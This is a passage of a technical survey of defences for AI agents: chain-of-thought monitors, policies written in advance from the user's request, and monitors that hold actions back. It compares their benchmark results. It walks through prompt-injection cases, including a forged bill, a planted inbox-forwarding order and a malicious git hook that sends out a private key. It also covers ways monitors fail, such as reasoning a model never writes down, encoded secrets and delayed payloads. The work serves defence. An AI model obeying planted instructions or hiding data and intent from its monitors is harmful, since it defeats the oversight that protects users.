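Most current models write a chain of thought before they act, a working text that users often don't see in full. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) called it a new opportunity for safety because a monitor can check it for an intention to misbehave, but they said the opportunity may be fragile.

There is a strong case for showing a reviewer the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors across 24 test environments and found that, in almost every setting, those that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs. They also improved faster with more computing time. OpenAI's explanation is that training rewards a model for its results and doesn't penalise what it writes in its reasoning,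 so the model has an incentive to make its reasoning useful but none to make it look good.

In one experiment in that work, the researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors that read the model's reasoning about the question improved more than monitors that read only its reply. The models were less forthcoming in their replies than in their reasoning. So Anthropic's finding about the agent's messages may not apply to its reasoning.

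The two companies' results also conflict less than they seem to. Many of OpenAI's tests examined why a model had behaved as it did, for example whether it had relied on a hint, and often only the reasoning contains that information. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes examples in which a small model's reasoning linked its answer to a supplied cue, but its final answer omitted the link. A permission check is meant to establish whether the user authorised the action. The agent's reasoning could show that it took "old branches" to include remote ones, but not whether the user meant to include them.

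The case against relying on reasoning has grown stronger during 2026. A monitor can use a model's reasoning only if the model needs to write it down, and newer models need to do this less. AISI tested this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems without any written working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the comparison managed problems that would take about six minutes. Choosing which branches to delete probably takes less thought than either set of problems.

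*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full report, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Better base models can do more without written reasoning, and some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects reasoning to become a poorer guide as models improve.

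Developers may be able to slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The method uses no monitor during training, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and in some models they hadn't degraded. It is unknown whether the method would work in the largest models.

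Anthropic and OpenAI currently withhold the agent's reasoning from the reviewer that approves its actions, and both describe reasoning monitors as a separate, complementary safeguard. This division makes sense if the monitor can only add objections, so that the agent's reasoning can count against an action but not in its favor. Reasoning that reveals a plan to get around a rule is good evidence against an action, but a claim that the action is harmless is weak evidence for it, because a mistaken agent would write the same thing.

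A reasoning monitor can still cause false refusals. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless actions, it would stop about 100 in every 10,000, compared with about 40 for auto mode's classifier. For most coding work, it would be more practical to send the flags to a delayed review and let them block only irreversible actions.

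## Can the user's intent be turned into rules in advance?

An external layer can protect its rules from planted text by fixing them before the agent reads any untrusted content. When the user sends a request, the agent hasn't read any yet, so a model can translate the request into rules at that point, and ordinary code can then apply them to every action. A document the agent opens later may still mislead it, but can't change what the rules permit. However, the model has to write the rules before the agent has looked up facts that many requests depend on.

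### One request turned into rules

Suppose a user tells an agent with access to a bank account to "pay the attached bill". Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, use almost the same request as an example of a task that an agent can plan completely in advance. The steps are to read the file and send the money. A model could derive these rules before the agent opens the attachment:

| Part of the rules | What the request settles | What it leaves open |
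|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read a file and send money, nothing else | |
| File | The attachment | |
| Number of payments | One | |
| Amount | | The figure, which only the bill contains |
| Destination | | The account number, which only the bill contains |

These rules already block many attacks. If the bill contains a hidden instruction to email the user's bank statements to a stranger, the agent can't follow it because it has no permission to send email. But the amount and the account number matter most, and their only source is a document that a stranger may have written or altered. A rule that accepts any account number in the bill would let the agent pay a forged one, but the user couldn't pay the bill if the rule accepted none.

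### CaMeL: the request as a program

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, turns the request into a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A separate "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material, has no tools and returns values in a fixed format. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. For the bill, the plan might look like this:

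```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
details = query_ai_assistant(f"Find the payee and amount in: {bill}", Payment)
send_money(details.payee, details.amount)
```

Hidden text in the bill might fool the quarantined model, but it can only change the values in `details`, not add a fourth line to the program. To limit the effect of such changes, the interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tool, the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

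Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, adds a check before the program starts. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that explores every path through those states, to test the plan against written rules. One sample rule forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from a tainted source. The bill plan would fail because both values come from the quarantined model, whose output CaMeLoT ranks as least trusted. The rule would therefore block payment of a genuine bill as well as a forged one.

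When a plan fails, the checker returns the path that broke the rule, and the privileged model can write a new plan. This works well when the plan only lacks a step. For example, if a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, the model can add a step to request it. A new plan for the bill would help only if a trusted source, such as the user's list of saved payees, also contained the account number.

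Checking in advance also avoids running a long task that is bound to fail at its last step. But the check assumes a loop might repeat any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python is hard to analyse before it runs, which rules out strong guarantees about where information goes. CaMeLoT avoids part of this difficulty because CaMeL's interpreter doesn't accept some features that are hard to analyse, such as open-ended loops.

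### Why information-flow labels spread

The records that CaMeL attaches to values are information-flow labels. A label typically indicates whether the source is trustworthy and how confidential the information is. When a program combines two values, the result inherits the restrictions of both. This is manageable in ordinary software because an instruction that adds two numbers uses only those two numbers.

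A language model processes everything in its context together. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, nobody can yet trace labels through a model, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of every input. *AgentKernel* gives the example of a session that contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). Under that assumption, anything the model writes next is untrusted and secret, even if it only repeats the user's preference. The agent then can't publish the text, because it might contain the email, or use it to direct a sensitive action, because it might reflect the web page. After a few steps like this, nearly everything carries every restriction, a problem called label explosion.

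CaMeL reduces the spread by keeping values in separate variables. The bill's file name was part of the plan, so it stays trusted after the program has read the bill. *AgentKernel* instead divides a conversation into segments, works out which segments support each item in the agent's memory, and gives the item the least restrictive label that those segments justify. The user's preference then stays trusted and public. However, an attacker who blurs the boundaries between segments could get an item a label that is too lenient, a weakness that a single label for the whole session doesn't have.

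Designers can also allow controlled exceptions. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes one for individual fields of an action. A model may propose a value it found in an untrusted document, but trusted code has to validate the value and release it for one named field. The amount on the bill could then fill the payment's amount field, but it couldn't choose the payee, mark the payment as approved or trigger a second payment. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, the system completed 231 tasks safely and let through no action with an unauthorised field, effect or trigger.

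This is probably the narrowest way to get the bill paid, but its safety depends on how the code validates the account number. Code that only tests whether the number is well formed will accept a forger's account, while comparing it with a list of saved payees will block the forger but also a real bill from a new supplier.

### Progent: rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a policy between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's design. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

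In their main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week" says. The policy changes as follows:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up Slack details and post to Slack.
3. The agent learns that the Slack account is called `alice`. The model proposes restricting Slack posts to that account.
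4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the instruction fools the model, the model may propose adding a tool to send email.

Progent applies a proposed change automatically only if the new policy allows no tool call that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this for each tool. The restriction to `alice` passes. The changes in steps 2 and 4 widen the policy, so they need approval from a person or a preset rule.

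*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's updates because they rely on a model to ignore malicious text in tool results, so planted text could loosen the policy. It doesn't discuss Progent's solver check, which appears in the version revised by May 2026 and prevents any loosening without approval. But the solver can't distinguish step 2 from step 4. In both, a message the agent read led to a request for more tools, so whoever approves the change has to know which one the user would want.

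A change that narrows the policy can also serve an attacker. The initial policy for the bill would have to allow payments to any account, because the request doesn't contain the account number. If a forged bill then led the model to allow payments only to the forger's account, the solver would correctly classify the change as a narrowing, since that account was already allowed, and Progent would apply it without asking anyone. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

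### A certificate for each request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that a gateway issue a short-lived certificate for each request. The gateway derives the certificate only from the user's own message and treats attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's earlier replies as untrusted. The certificate lists the kinds of action the user asked for, the records those actions may touch, and limits such as a maximum amount.

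The gateway first hides every tool that the request doesn't justify, so an agent summarising records never sees the tool for exporting them. Then it compares each proposed call with the certificate. If the user asked for a new entry of 23.50, the gateway refuses an entry of 2,350 even though the agent chose the right tool. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they approve, the gateway issues a certificate for the search, and issues another for the deletion only after the user has picked a record. For the bill, the certificate could cover one payment but would have no payee or amount, so the gateway would have to ask the user or prepare a draft for review.

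This design can guarantee that a certificate never lets an agent do more than the organisation's standing permissions allow, because every action must satisfy both. Whether actions also stay within the user's request depends on the certificate describing that request correctly and the gateway correctly predicting what each call will do.

The tests suggest that writing accurate certificates is much harder than enforcing them. When Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves, the gateway accepted no unjustified actions in 176 scripted cases. When three open-weight models wrote them, the gateway accepted unjustified drafts in 40 of 198 trials that involved attacks or ambiguous requests. The models correctly identified the kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the permitted records only 18% to 58% of the time.

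None of the 40 unjustified drafts took effect, but none of the 108 trials with legitimate tasks finished either. Thirty-six ended in a draft for someone to review, and most of the others failed because the agent made a malformed call. A system that completes no legitimate work will also complete few attacks, so the lack of completed attacks isn't strong evidence of safety. Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded runs as if the gateway had required precise limits in every certificate. That eliminated all 40 unjustified drafts but cut the share of legitimate trials that produced a draft from 33% to 14%.

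### CSAgent: rules written before any request

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, have developers prepare the rules when they build an application. Their system, CSAgent, stores a set of rules for each function and each reason a user might have for using it. For deleting a file, for example:

- If the user wants to clear temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough.
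- If the user wants to remove a particular file, the request must mention it, and the file must not be critical to the system.
- If the user wants to tidy up duplicates, a recent backup must exist.

When a request arrives, a model picks the matching reasons from this fixed list, and code checks the rules before each action. The model can still pick the wrong reason, but it can't invent a new rule. Gong and colleagues chose this approach partly because rules a model writes during a task are inconsistent. When they had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with randomness set to a minimum, the results scored only about 0.76 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.60 for similarity in meaning alone. Two users with the same request could therefore get different protection.

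A developer could also add useful context that is missing from the user's request. For example, the rules for paying bills might require a saved payee and an amount below a limit, conditions that nobody could derive from the words "pay the attached bill".

### AgentKernel: from a judgement to kernel limits

*AgentKernel* first checks each tool call against fixed rules, which takes less than a millisecond, and uses a model to judge the user's intent only if the rules can't decide. It also gives the kernel a list of the file paths, network addresses and domain-name lookups that this run of the tool may use. These limits still apply after a script starts, and any process that the tool starts inherits them. A trusted program pauses any process that breaks them. Afterwards, another component compares the recorded actions with the agent's plan, which can reveal steps that the agent claimed to have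 taken but didn't.

For the bill, such a list could restrict the payment tool to the bank's server, but it couldn't check the payee, because the account number is inside the encrypted request. *AgentKernel* supports the design with an argument about its structure and lists no experiments among its contributions.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested several of these designs on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga used. It has 97 user tasks, and its attacks are instructions hidden in the agent's tool results. Researchers usually report how many attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent still completes.

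| Design | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (2025) | Not given | Near zero, according to Li and colleagues | Still high, according to Li and colleagues |
| Progent (2025, revised 2026) | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same as without it |
| CSAgent (2025) | 47.2% | 2.0% | Fell from 53.8% to 35.5% under attack |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the teams used different models and settings. CSAgent reduced task completion most in the Slack tasks, where completion under attack fell from 65% to 18%. Gong and colleagues explain that many AgentDojo tasks rely on online sources, which they had classed as untrusted. They add that their test ended a task as soon as a check failed. In real use, CSAgent could prompt the user and continue.

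Progent's 1.0% attack success rate is mostly due to the model that wrote the policies. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every expansion, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the result doesn't test it. With the initial policy alone and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Automatically denying every expansion gave the best security of the fully automatic settings, and having a person review every policy reduced attack success to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to do. The 6% figure probably depends on the benchmark, where most tasks are predictable, and on a standing rule that let the agent use harmless read-only tools throughout.

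### When the steps appear along the way

Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of what it finds. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent keep to its first plan and ignore every instruction it reads. To test defences without that shortcut, they built AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 combinations of a task with an attack. The tasks take an average of about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and the site might then email a one-time code that the agent has to find.

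They reported these results for agents running GPT-4o in 2026:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |

CaMeL's program is complete before the agent reaches the checkout page, so it has no step for logging in. Progent can add permissions during the task, but with more tools to choose from, the model often assigned the wrong ones, and the errors accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. Its best result was with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 25% of the tasks, compared with about 52% without a defence. The most usable defence in the comparison was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. It completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of attacks against it succeeded.

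A score of zero may partly reflect the set-up. *AutoDojo* (2026), another test of defences, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn runs because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools. By its count, 12 of AgentDyn's requests leave the action itself open, 30 leave open only details such as a recipient or an amount, and 18 specify everything. CaMeL completed none of those 18 either, perhaps because its policies didn't suit the new tools or because the tasks involved unexpected steps such as logins. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed a fallback that several of these designs depend on.

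Still, 42 of the 60 requests leave something unspecified, so the gap in the bill example is typical of this benchmark. The tasks are deliberately difficult, and the proportion in everyday use could be lower. When the missing fact turns up during the task, someone has to either extend the rules or decide on each action later, as Kairos does by holding effects back.

### Does the policy match the request?

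The formal checks in these designs compare one set of rules with another. Progent's solver compares a new policy with the old one, and Zhu and Wang's gateway compares a certificate with standing permissions. CaMeLoT comes closer to checking the user's intent, because it can also extract requirements from the user's request and test the plan against them. But a model extracts those requirements, and the code that checks them only rejects ones that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. It can't detect a requirement that the model misunderstood or left out.

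*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a correct translation as one where the request and the policy agree about which actions are authorised in every situation the agent can reach. It calls this mutual entailment. Nobody can prove it directly, because a request in ordinary language can have several meanings and a solver needs just one. The paper identifies three open problems:

- **Definitions:** The policy needs a fixed meaning for words such as "sensitive" or "trusted", which the request rarely supplies. In the branch example, the word is "old".
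- **Checking:** Any automatic comparison with ordinary language will sometimes be wrong. Restricting how people phrase requests or what policies can express might make it reliable enough.
- **Translation:** Whatever writes the policy should come with a limit on how far the policy can depart from the request, and it should be able to revise the policy as the task changes.

Without such a check, translating the request only moves the context problem to an earlier step. A model infers what the user meant, and the code enforces that interpretation even if it is wrong. For example, *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that gives an agent only the abilities listed in a declaration of its task, but its security analysis assumes that the declaration comes from a trusted source. The DelegateGuard tests showed that one unnecessary entry in a grant can badly weaken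 this kind of protection.

The designers can reasonably reply that moving the guess is valuable in itself, because the model makes it before reading anything an attacker wrote. Shi and colleagues point out that the initial policy, which the model writes from trusted text alone, stopped most of the attacks in their test. Several designs also limit the damage from a bad translation. Progent lets an organisation write permanent rules that no generated policy can override, and Zhu and Wang's certificates can only reduce an agent's permissions. Gong and colleagues accept that perfect policies are as impractical as bug-free software, but argue that because fixed rules are the same for every user, developers can collect reports of mistakes and correct them for everyone.

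These replies are stronger against planted instructions than against misunderstandings. A limit on permissions doesn't help when the user has the right to delete remote branches and the model wrongly infers that the user wants them deleted. Correcting shared rules helps the next user but doesn't restore the branches.

A person can check the translation instead, and a short policy should be easier to review than many permission prompts. Someone who reads "may delete branches on the shared server" before the agent starts could notice the mistake. For the bill, they would see a rule that allows one payment to any account. They could refuse it or add a limit, but they couldn't spot a forged account number, because the agent hasn't opened the bill yet.

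## Does it help to hold an action until more is known?

Rules written before a task starts can't include facts that the agent finds along the way. An external layer can deal with this by withholding an action it can't yet judge, letting the agent continue as if the action had happened, and deciding later from a longer record. This only helps if the agent can continue without the action's real result and its later steps reveal something useful.

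### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Most of the layers described so far allow or block an action when the agent attempts it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor whose only response to a coming violation is to terminate the program can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that some bad event must never happen, and nothing the program does later can repair a violation. The rule against sending messages after reading a file is a safety property, because a monitor can stop the forbidden message without knowing what the program would have done next.

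Other rules depend on what comes next. One of Schneider's examples is that a customer must not pay for a service the seller doesn't provide. Suppose a shop's program charges the customer's card and then books the delivery. A run that ends after the charge breaks the rule, but one that also completes the booking satisfies it. When the program attempts the charge, the monitor can't determine whether the booking will follow. If it allows the charge and the program then crashes, the customer has paid for nothing. Stopping the program at every charge would prevent this, but it would also block every purchase.

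The monitor could enforce a stricter safety property instead, such as a ban on all charges. Schneider points out that a stricter rule still prevents every violation of the original one, but it may also forbid acceptable runs, and the strictest possible rule forbids everything. Similarly, an external layer that refuses every action it can't confirm is acceptable may block acceptable ones.

### Suppressing a step and inserting it later

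Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. In the shop, such a monitor could work like this:

1. The program tries to charge the card. The monitor suppresses the charge and records it.
2. The program continues and tries to book the delivery.
3. The monitor inserts the charge and then allows the booking.

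If the program crashes after the first step, the customer pays nothing. The monitor can therefore enforce a rule that a stop-only monitor can't, without blocking legitimate orders.

Their early results assumed that every program eventually ends. A second paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, extends the theory to programs that may run forever. Edit automata can enforce what the paper calls infinite renewal properties on these programs. A run that satisfies such a property keeps reaching points where everything so far is acceptable, and at each one the monitor can release the actions it has withheld. These properties include every safety property and some other rules. Edit automata still cannot enforce rules about pairs of runs, such as the scheduling assistant's.

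The theory also assumes that the program doesn't need the result of a suppressed action. Reddy (2009) notes in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* that in many real systems a program can't continue until an action returns a result. If the shop's program waits for the card company's confirmation before it books the delivery, a monitor that withholds the charge will never receive the booking.

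Ligatti and Reddy therefore modelled the opposite extreme, in which every action has to return a result. Their monitors can change results as well as actions, but they can't put off a decision indefinitely, an ability the researchers call "normally unrealistic". A more flexible monitor would have to detect when the program is waiting for a result, and for which action. A layer that holds an agent's actions likewise needs some way to tell which results the agent is waiting for.

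### How Kairos holds an action

Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine. The agent can affect the outside world only through its project folder, its network connection and the terminal it shares with the user. All three pass through a monitor on the host computer. A script the agent writes reaches the monitor just as a tool call does, so the agent can't use one to avoid the check.

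The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. What happens to a deferred effect depends on its type.

| Effect | What the monitor does if it defers | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a project file | Applies the change to a staged copy | A folder that looks as if the change had happened |
| A network request that changes something | Holds the request at a proxy | A stand-in reply |
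| A network request that fetches content | Gets a decision before sending the request | The real reply or a refusal, after a wait |

For files, Kairos puts a writable layer on top of a read-only view of the real folder, and the agent works with the two combined. If the monitor releases the changes, it merges the layer into the real folder. Otherwise, it discards the layer. For requests, Kairos assumes that the agent needs the answer to a GET request, the standard way to fetch a page, but can continue without the answer to a request that changes something. This assumption is a simple solution to the problem Ligatti and Reddy raised, but it will sometimes be wrong. For example, an agent that books a room may need the booking number for its next step.

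After the monitor defers an effect, the agent continues from a stand-in reply, so its later steps may depend on something the monitor will discard. The monitor holds the dependent effects too and resolves them as a group. It has to decide before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine, and no later than the end of the task. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time, so a second effect that needs holding forces a decision on the first. If the monitor refuses an effect, it notifies the agent, because it can't remove the stand-in reply from the agent's context.

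### The repository hook

In the main example, a user called Alice has an agent set up a code repository. The agent follows a guide in which an attacker has planted an instruction to install a pre-commit hook, a script that git runs before it records each set of changes. Refusing all such hooks would break legitimate setups. But if the monitor releases this one, the hook will stay in the repository even if a later check catches it doing something malicious.

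1. The agent writes the hook. Its content comes from an untrusted guide, so the monitor defers the write, and the hook exists only in the staged layer.
2. The agent continues its work and records some changes in git, which runs the hook inside the virtual machine.
3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to an outside address. The policy refuses this.
4. A decision model receives the record, including the attempted theft, and discards the hook.

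A harmless hook would not have made such an attempt, so the decision model could have released it. Waiting helps here because the hook runs during the task. If the agent never recorded any changes, or if the hook waited a week before sending anything, the task would end before that evidence appeared, and the decision model would have to judge the hook without it. An attacker who knows how Kairos works could add such a delay.

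### How the monitor decides what to defer

The operator writes a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. For each effect, the monitor asks three questions:

1. Does a rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the destination receive the data that the effect carries?

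If no rule forbids the effect and the other two answers are yes, the monitor releases it. Otherwise it defers the effect.

The monitor can't follow a value through a language model, so it compares text. It collects values from trusted sources, which can include the user's request, and tests whether a steering value equals one of them, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. It also searches the outgoing effect for any piece of the sensitive content. If the monitor misses a match with a trusted value, it only defers the effect, but if it misses sensitive content, it may let that content out.

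When a user asks an agent to "pay the attached bill", the account number appears only in the bill, so the monitor holds the payment. The decision model then receives the user's request, the policy, the session record and a note that the number came from the bill. Hempel and colleagues state the source in words because language models treat a label such as "untrusted" as if it settled the decision.

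The decision model can release only what the policy deferred, and it can't override a refusal. If it fails to answer or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect. The operator can also have a person make these decisions.

Holding the payment doesn't expose a forged bill, because nothing the agent does afterwards is likely to show whose account it is. Holding the deletion also wouldn't help much with the request to "clean up old branches". If the policy lists the repository host as trusted, the branch names count as trusted too, and the monitor may release the deletion without anyone's approval. Even if the monitor did hold it, the agent's later steps wouldn't show whether the user had meant the remote branches.

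### Results on AgentDojo

Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the decision model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
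| Kairos, refusing everything uncertain | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

With Kairos, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did undefended. It completed more under attack, partly because an undefended agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's task. When Kairos refuses an effect, it prompts the agent to continue with the rest of the request. The results were similar with two open-weight agents. Attack success fell from 28.3% to 1.3% with one and from 32.3% to 2.4% with the other, and both completed almost as many ordinary tasks as they did without Kairos.

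The researchers ran each configuration once, and no person was available to approve blocked actions. Human approval could have helped Progent. Progent's developers measured a much lower attack success rate with different models and settings, so its position in this table depends on the setup.

CaMeL stopped more attacks than Kairos but completed far fewer tasks. The study's main score is the share of ordinary tasks completed times the share of attacks that failed, which gives Kairos 82.8, Progent 69.2 and CaMeL 37.9. By this measure, cutting the success rate of attacks on Kairos from 2.7% to 0.2% would add only about two points. An operator who considers a successful attack much worse than an unfinished task could reasonably rank the systems differently.

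### Was it the waiting that helped?

The last row of the table shows a strict version of Kairos that refuses everything the policy would defer. It stopped about as many attacks as the full system but completed only half as many ordinary tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided most of the security in this test, and the rest of the system made it possible to complete the ordinary tasks that the strict version could not. In ordinary runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the decision model, and the model released all but one of the effects it received.

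However, the strict version removed both the waiting and the decision model. A decision model that judged each uncertain action immediately might have recovered many of the same tasks. The researchers also note that none of their benchmarks includes an attack whose steps each look legitimate, which is where waiting should help most. The results are good evidence for giving a reviewer limited authority over uncertain cases, but they don't show how much it helps to delay the decision.

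In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested attacks closer to this kind. Their system stages an agent's file changes, holds its outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the company's chat. Each step is a normal part of investigating a fault, but together they could expose the key.

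Cordon intercepted the harmful effect in all 45 test workflows. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. This result supports judging a task as a whole, but the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. All 45 were risky, so the test didn't measure how often Cordon would block a harmless task that looks similar. In separate tests on ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, Cordon didn't reduce the completion rate.

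### Open-ended tasks and adaptive attackers

Hempel and colleagues also tested Kairos on AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to change its plan, and on AutoDojo, where an attacking model rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. The figures for the other defences come from the benchmarks' developers.

| Defence | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack | AutoDojo: attacks that succeeded | AutoDojo: tasks completed without an attack |
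|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| Kairos | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.8% | 65.3% |

The AgentDyn result is the best evidence that a layer can stay useful when the legitimate steps can't be known in advance. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out because its program is fixed.

Kairos completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent on AgentDyn when there was an attack (37.1% compared with 55.5%). Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual completion rate, but tasks with two or more kept only 62%. Holds accumulate because each release covers a single effect. If the decision model approves a message to an address found in a web page, the address remains untrusted, so the monitor will also defer the next message to it. Letting one approval cover later effects would reduce interruptions but make a wrong approval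 more harmful.

The comparison doesn't include Meta SecAlign. Its results in AgentDyn's original tests would give it a score of about 50, almost the same as Kairos's 50.8, although the underlying agents were different.

On AutoDojo, Kairos and Progent performed about equally well. The attacks that got past Kairos targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. The decision model treated the attacker's instructions in the document as authorised by the user. The attacking model received only the result of each attempt, success or failure, so an attacker who understood Kairos and could study its decision model would probably succeed more than 8.8% of the time.

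### Named tools in the tests, files and requests in use

The three benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so they had no virtual-machine boundary for Kairos to monitor. The researchers wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. Their policies specified which tools were reversible and which argument contained the destination. If an agent sent an email, for example, the monitor received the name of the email tool and a labelled recipient.

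At the real boundary, the monitor would receive a web request and have to infer from its contents that it was sending an email. The researchers concede that this creates a semantic gap. A policy about paths, destinations and values can express only some of the rules that a policy about tools can, so the monitor has to defer the remaining cases. The decision model then has to infer what the agent was doing from a record of files and requests.

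The attack and completion rates therefore apply to Kairos's decision procedure when it has well-labelled information. With real file operations and requests, the monitor might defer more effects and the decision model might make more mistakes, but the tests didn't measure either.

### What is guaranteed and what is only measured

Kairos guarantees confinement: every effect that leaves the virtual machine goes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and an effect that the monitor refuses never gets out. These guarantees apply whether the agent is under attack, has hostile goals or has made a mistake.

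The guarantees depend on the isolation and the monitor working correctly, and on the agent having no other channel to the outside. Kairos also allows all traffic to the company that runs the agent's model, on the assumption that this company won't help an attacker. The guarantees don't cover what an outside service does after it receives a released request. At OpenAI, for instance, the agents reached the internet through a service they had permission to use.

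Authorisation, the choice of which effects to release, has no such guarantee. Matching fails if the agent changes a value, for example by encoding a private key before sending it, because the search looks for the key's original text. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent may follow planted instructions but won't disguise values. This assumption is weak, because an attacker could plant an instruction to encode them. The destination check still offers some protection, since the monitor would defer a request to an address that no trusted source had supplied. The greater risk is that the agent sends an encoded secret to a destination already trusted under the policy, such as a public code repository.

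Matching also can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one. If the policy marks a file as sensitive, the agent can copy the data into another file that isn't marked and read it from there.

The decision model is vulnerable for a different reason. To judge effects that depend on untrusted text, it has to read that text, which may contain an argument for releasing them. Firm rules limit the damage, because the decision model can't release anything they forbid. The researchers left such rules out of the benchmark tests so that they wouldn't be blocking known attacks by design. A deployed system with well-chosen rules might stop more attacks than the tested one.

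### Actions that cannot wait

When an agent fetches a web page, it usually needs the page before it can continue. Kairos can't hold such a request, so the decision model has to judge it immediately, using only the record so far. This is a serious limit because a fetch can also send out stolen data, as the image request did in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, though Kairos might still refuse a request like that. Kairos also doesn't hold the agent's replies to the user.

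Other actions can be undone, even if the agent needs their results. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately, so the agent receives real confirmations, and cancels them if a later step fails. It holds the email, which nobody can unsend, and sends the agent a message that the email is queued.

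In a test, Atomix stopped all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones. This depends on developers correctly identifying which tools have irreversible effects. Undoing an action can also cost money, such as a hotel's cancellation fee. Atomix doesn't check whether the user wanted the email, but a developer can add a separate check for that just before the release.

A long delay can also make an action out of date. If another task changes a booking while the first is waiting, Atomix cancels the waiting task so that it doesn't act on old information. But Atomix tracks only changes made through Atomix itself, so it might not detect that the user rebooked the hotel by phone.

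### Time and tokens

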